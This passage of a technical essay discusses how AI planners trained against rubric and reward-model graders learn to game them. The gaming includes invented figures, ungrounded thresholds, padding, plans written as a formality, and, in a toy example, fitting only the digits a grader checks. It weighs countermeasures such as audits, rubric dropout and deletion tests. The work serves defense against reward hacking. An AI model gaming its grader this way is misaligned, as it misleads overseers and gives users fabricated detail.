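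The reward model had other weaknesses that a length penalty wouldn't fix. Lamparth and colleagues describe an independent audit of it. The auditors rewrote texts without changing their length and compared the reward model's scores with a strong LLM judge's preferences. Ten of the 17 features they tested, including invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official, raised the reward model's scores but made the judge less likely to prefer the text. Because length can't explain this result, it is unusually direct support for the premise that graders favor the look of detail. The auditors caution that a planner won't necessarily learn to exploit every such preference.

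Unlike a length penalty, a word cap has no effect until the plan reaches the limit, where each added word must displace another. "Flag endpoints above 437 ms" takes five words. Adding the reason for that threshold, "last month's 95th percentile", takes four more, and telling the engineer what to do if no endpoint qualifies takes perhaps ten. If the grader gives credit for figures and seldom requires reasons, a planner at its limit scores higher by replacing the reason with another figure. Nobody has tested this on plans, but developers should look for this substitution first.

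### Why stored texts can't reveal the shift

Developers need to know what the planner will write after training on a corrected reward. They often check the correction by scoring a fixed collection of texts before and after it, to see whether longer texts still score higher. This doesn't show how the planner's writing will change, because the stored texts stay the same whatever the new reward is.

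Lamparth and colleagues prove that this gap can hide both success and failure. Their proof uses a simple model with three features, which for plans could be length, invented figures and usefulness. The original reward adds up all three, and the correction removes length. Let $\rho_{LF}$ be the correlation between length and invented figures in the planner's own texts before training, $\rho_{LU}$ the correlation between length and usefulness, and $\beta$ the strength of the KL penalty. In standard deviations, the correction changes the trained planner's averages by

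$$\Delta_{\text{figures}} = -\frac{\rho_{LF}}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{usefulness}} = -\frac{\rho_{LU}}{\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, removing the reward for length lowers usefulness by half a standard deviation if the planner's longer plans tend to be more useful ($\rho_{LU} = 0.5$), and raises it by the same amount if they tend to be less useful ($\rho_{LU} = -0.5$). If the shorter plans contain more figures ($\rho_{LF} = -0.5$), removing the reward increases invented figures. A collection of texts from other writers gives identical results in all these cases, because the correlations are among the planner's own plans. Knowing the true quality of every stored text would not distinguish the cases.

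If the planner itself wrote the stored texts, however, a developer can estimate what training will do by giving more weight to the texts that the new reward favors. The estimate becomes unreliable if training leads to plans the planner hardly ever wrote before.

A published correction that estimates how a reward model's score varies with length and subtracts the trend shows the same problem in practice. Across all the answers to a set of everyday prompts, it cut the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, all four newer reward models in the test favored shorter answers after the correction, and three had a stronger length bias than before. When the reward models chose the best of several answers, the correction improved the choices of two models and worsened those of two others. Fein and colleagues' method of removing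 a verbosity direction did better in the same test, improving the choices of four reward models out of five. Corrections for length can therefore work, but a developer has to look at newly generated texts to find out whether a given one does.

To test a word cap, a developer could train a planner briefly with and without the cap and compare the new plans. The developer could count figures with no stated basis and instructions that begin with "if", and have someone other than the training grader judge usefulness. Even a thorough comparison covers only the features somebody thought to measure. Lamparth and colleagues recommend repeating such checks with at least two starting models. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out substitution.

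### Criteria that penalize bad detail

Since most rubrics give little weight to faults, a developer can add criteria for them. He and colleagues did this in AdvancedIF (2025), their work on training models to follow instructions. According to Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, the method appends a fixed set of negative criteria for known ways of gaming the grader, and writing these takes extra work. Two such criteria for plans might be:

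> The plan contains a figure that doesn't come from the task materials, a calculation in the plan, or a step for setting it.

> The plan requires a tool or component where a simpler choice would do the same job.

A grader using the figure criterion would catch Plan B's 437 ms, 12.5%, 0.82 and 36 hours, and would need only the plan and the task description to do so. The deduction has to be larger than the credit the rubric awards for naming a figure. A planner could still learn to write "437 ms, last month's 95th percentile" without having seen any records, so the grader should have to quote the passage in the task materials that supports the number.

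The criterion on tools is harder to apply because the grader must imagine a simpler choice and judge whether it would be good enough. Goel and colleagues' guidelines already included economy and a good rationale, but their training grader judged cost poorly and the plans grew more complicated. Heavy penalties can also lead models to omit useful content, as happened when Wang, Yang and colleagues rewarded models only for supported claims. Awarding points for a sound way to set a threshold gives the planner a better option than leaving thresholds out.

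### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues keep the criteria unchanged but drop a random subset of them at each training step before calculating the reward. All the answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. Evaluation always uses the full rubric. Dropping criteria is meant to stop a stock phrase that satisfies one criterion from earning that criterion's reward every time.

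They trained Qwen3 models on medical and scientific questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the held-out grader, scored answers to separate benchmark questions. The table gives Sonnet's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model. The late scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Share of criteria dropped | Medical, best score | Medical, late score | Science, best score | Science, late score |
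|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Peak scores were similar with and without dropout. A developer who stopped the full-rubric science run at its peak would have a model about ten points better than those from late in the dropout runs, so dropout mainly helps developers who can't tell when to stop training.

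The share of dropped criteria also matters. On the medical questions, dropping about 60% gave a late score of 27.7%, slightly worse than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that makes an answer good. Giving extra weight to the criteria that best separated the answers did worse still, at 27.0%.

Nearly all of these results come from single training runs. One medical setup with a 4-billion-parameter model had two runs, and its late scores were 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% for the full rubric. Because two runs of the same setup differed by three points, the medical gains of one to three points are hard to trust. The gains of six to seven points on science are more convincing.

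Plans pose a further difficulty because one habit can satisfy several criteria. If a stock threshold meets three of ten criteria and the developer drops five at random at each step, all three disappear in only 21 of the 252 possible selections, or 8% of steps. The threshold earns credit in the other 92%. Yang and colleagues therefore group criteria with similar wording and drop each group as a unit. With the three in one group, the threshold would go unrewarded about half the time. Grouped dropout beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in their six main comparisons, although ordinary dropout did better in an earlier pair of runs in the setup with repeats.

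Neither version would have removed the main incentive in Goel and colleagues' study. Their specificity guideline applied to every rubric item, so dropping items would have left it in force. To remove the incentive, they would have had to suspend the guideline on some steps, which would also have let vague plans pass on those steps.

### Auditing a sample of details

More data from the same grader can't replace a check of the facts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies a grader that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Its scores don't depend on which accepted answers are wrong, so the complete training record would look the same if all of them were right. A planner's record would likewise look the same whether a figure of 437 ms was invented or came from last month's data. Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor can find the accepted errors from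 this record alone. No automatic correction based on the record is guaranteed to reduce these errors without also reducing correct answers.

An audit adds the missing information by establishing whether an accepted answer is really correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to adjust each training update. Let $g$ be the direction in which ordinary training moves the model's parameters, $p_H$ the probability that the model gives one of the wrong answers that audits have found, and $s$ the strength of the adjustment. They add

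$$u = -s\left(\nabla p_H - \frac{g \cdot \nabla p_H}{\|g\|^2}\, g\right)$$

The first term makes the wrong answers less likely. The second removes any part of the adjustment that would change how fast the grader's overall acceptance rate rises. Because every accepted answer is either right or wrong, the probability that the adjustment takes from wrong answers goes to correct ones. The guarantee assumes the audits cover all the wrong answers the model gives, but the method can still work with partial coverage if the errors the audits catch resemble the ones they miss.

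They tested this on a toy task in which a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, had to replace a series of digits according to rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and the prompt contained a hint that was correct only for those two. After ordinary training, the grader accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

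A quarter was probably enough because the model cheated mainly by copying the hint, so catching one case taught it about the others. A planner can invent thresholds, durations, sampling rates and test results, and auditing one of these may do little to prevent the rest. The model had also seen correct answers before this training began, whereas a planner without access to records has no sound threshold to fall back on.

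A simpler method is to check a few details in each plan and deduct points for invented ones. Suppose a plan has twenty details worth one point each, and an auditor checks one at random. An invented detail escapes 95% of the time, so the penalty must be 19 points to bring its expected gain to zero ($0.95 \times 1 - 0.05 \times 19 = 0$). Even this large penalty hardly affects a planner that looks things up. If one in ten of its figures is wrong, each detail still earns 0.9 points on average.

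GRPO would weaken such a penalty, however, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If sixteen plans score the same and an auditor then penalizes one for an invented detail, that plan's advantage is about −3.9 whether the deduction is 5 points or 500. The other fifteen get a small positive advantage, including any with invented details that the auditor missed. Checking more details with a smaller penalty should therefore work better than relying on rare, severe penalties.

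The auditor also has to check details that take a lot of work to verify. If audits use web searches but never a rehearsal of the rollback, the planner can keep its score by inventing rollback times instead of software names, which would be another case of bias substitution.

### Signals from the model itself

Some measurements need no outside judge. Mahmoud and colleagues propose the self-internalization gap, which compares how a model writes with and without the rubric. They put the rubric in the model's prompt, had it write ten answers to each of 300 questions, and calculated how probable the model would have found the same answers without the rubric:

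$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\log P(\text{token} \mid \text{question}) - \log P(\text{token} \mid \text{question, rubric})\big]$$

If a typical token has probability 0.6 with the rubric and 0.5 without it, the gap is $\ln 0.5 - \ln 0.6 \approx -0.18$. As the model learns to write as if it had the rubric, the gap approaches zero.

In four training runs, the gap closely followed the score from the panel of three stronger judges, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. The two peaked within 100 steps of each other in every run, while the training grader's score kept rising until about the end. With the weak grader, a developer using the gap to decide when to stop would have stopped partway through. That would have been a good decision on the medical questions, since the model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

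The signal can show when a planner stops learning to meet the rubric's requirements, but not whether those requirements are the right ones. With the stronger grader, the gap kept closing until the last checkpoint, yet judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model on most medical prompts. If a planner responds to a specificity requirement by inventing thresholds, learning to do so without the requirement in its prompt would also close the gap.

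*U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) looks for uncertainty in the model's internal activations instead. It starts from words that express doubt or certainty, traces them back through the network to find the activation directions that lead toward saying them, and subtracts the certainty directions from the doubt directions. Projecting each token's activations onto the result maps where the model's reasoning shows ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence or general doubt. A combined score multiplies the signal at the end of the reasoning by the average entropy of the model's predictions.

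The method needs no examples of right and wrong answers. On four benchmarks with three reasoning models, the score predicted errors better than established methods, even when Braun and colleagues controlled for length. Pushing the activations along these directions also made models hesitate over simple questions, which suggests the directions affect behavior. Braun and colleagues adapted the method to detect reward hacking by changing the starting words, but they describe that evidence as preliminary.

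For plans, the map could show whether a planner detects missing information when it writes a threshold. Entropy might also help, because an arbitrary number is usually harder to predict than one copied from the task description. But a planner might write an ungrounded confidence cut-off of 0.85 with little entropy because such cut-offs are common. An uncertainty score would also probably miss padding made of true but useless detail, such as the names of Plan B's monitoring tools, which should produce no uncertainty because the tools exist.

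### The deletion test

Finding useless detail requires looking at what the executor does. In a deletion test, a developer runs the executor with the full plan and again with one detail removed, then compares the actions and success rates.

Suppose the shop builds a copy of its checkout service with a slow database query planted in it. A coding agent receives a plan that includes the instruction to compare query times from before and after Tuesday's release and the threshold of 437 ms. The agent works on a fresh copy 100 times with each version of the plan. These results are invented:

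| Version of the plan | Fault fixed | Change after deletion | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full plan | 78 of 100 | – | – |
| Without the query comparison | 60 of 100 | −18 points | −31 to −5 |
| Without the 437 ms threshold | 76 of 100 | −2 points | −14 to +10 |

With success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and $n$ runs of each version, the margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

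The query comparison clearly helps. The threshold's effect is still uncertain, because the result is consistent with anything from a 10-point drop in success to a 14-point gain. The developer would need about 1,160 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect.

Checking the agent's actions can answer the question with far fewer runs. Suppose that in all 100 runs without the threshold, the agent picked the endpoints that the 437 ms rule would have picked. The true share of runs in which it would choose differently is then very likely below 3%, since $0.97^{100}$ is about 0.05. If the threshold affects only the choice of endpoints, a share below 3% means it can't change the success rate by more than three percentage points.

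Judging an ungrounded number takes several copies of the service, because a threshold of 437 ms might happen to suit one fault and look valuable. The developer can replace it with 350 or 600 ms and repeat the test with different faults and different normal response times. An ungrounded figure should not improve results on average, while an instruction to take the threshold from last month's records should still help. Some copies also need a fix that fails, to test the rollback step.

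The effect of one detail can also depend on another. If the plan mentions the query comparison twice, deleting either mention may change nothing, while deleting both lowers the result by 18 points. A developer who removed every detail that seemed useless on its own would then remove the most useful instruction in the plan. The opposite error occurs when a severity score needs both a definition and a cut-off. Deleting either one makes the score useless, so testing them separately attributes the whole benefit to each.

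Testing twenty details one at a time, with 100 runs each, takes 2,100 runs including those for the full plan. Including each detail in a random half of the runs requires far fewer. With 200 runs, the developer gets about 100 with each detail and 100 without it, and can also look for pairs that matter together. However, this design tests each detail in a plan with half of its content missing, where an instruction may be worth more than it was in the original or may refer to a missing step.

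These tests assume that the agent uses the plan. If it ignores the plan, deleting even a good detail will make no difference. The developer can check by adding a harmless instruction that the agent would never follow by chance, such as saving its notes under an odd file name. If the file appears in 95 runs out of 100, the agent is at least reading and following instructions. If it appears in only 20, finding no difference after a deletion provides little evidence about the plan. A very capable agent may also not need advice that would help a weaker one, so the results apply only to agents like the one tested.

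The test takes so long that it is practical only for a sample of plans for tasks that a computer can repeat. Projects in Si and colleagues' study took an average of 103 hours. At that rate, two hundred runs of a research plan would take 20,600 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. A developer could instead ask a model to list its next ten actions with and without a given detail in the plan. This takes very little time and would expose many details that have no effect, but the model may not act as it lists.

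### Rewarding execution results

If the executor can run during training, a developer can reward the planner only for the executor's success, which removes the planner's incentive to impress a grader. The planner would then get no reward for Plan B's severity matrix. It would lose reward for a rule like DocRefine's, which blocks revisions to documentation that already scores well, whenever that rule kept the executor from fixing a fault.

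It doesn't remove padding that has no effect on a plan's success. Plans with and without the 437 ms threshold would succeed equally often, so nothing would discourage a planner that already writes such thresholds. A small length penalty would discourage them, but it would carry the risks that Lamparth and colleagues found.

Results are also a noisy signal. In the invented example, the query comparison raises success from 60% to 78%, a large effect. Yet if the developer runs each version of the plan once, the better plan wins 31% of the time, the worse one wins 13%, and they tie 56%. The planner needs many runs to learn a difference that a competent engineer would see by reading the two plans.

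A test of the result can be as incomplete as a grade of the plan. If the test measures only checkout speed, an agent could pass by switching off the fraud check. In Moya and colleagues' toy task, the grader checked only the last two digits of the result, and the model learned to get just those right.

When one model both plans and executes, rewarding a successful run makes the plan's text more likely along with the actions, whichever of them caused the success. If the model learns to diagnose slow services without consulting its plan, the reward no longer depends on what the plan contains. If it follows the plan in only one run out of five, an instruction that would add 18 points to the success rate if always followed adds only 3.6, and detecting the smaller effect takes about 25 times as many runs. The model may end up writing a plan as a formality and then doing something else. A format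 check, like the one in the final stage of Lu and colleagues' training, ensures that there is a plan but not that it matches the actions.

Adding a reward for following the plan brings back the incentive to write vague plans. Keeping the executor fixed while the planner trains is a better safeguard, because the plan can then raise the reward only by changing what the executor does. Even so, the planner may learn wording that works for that one executor but means little to the shop's engineers. To check for this, the developer can test whether a different agent, or a person, does better with the plans than without them.
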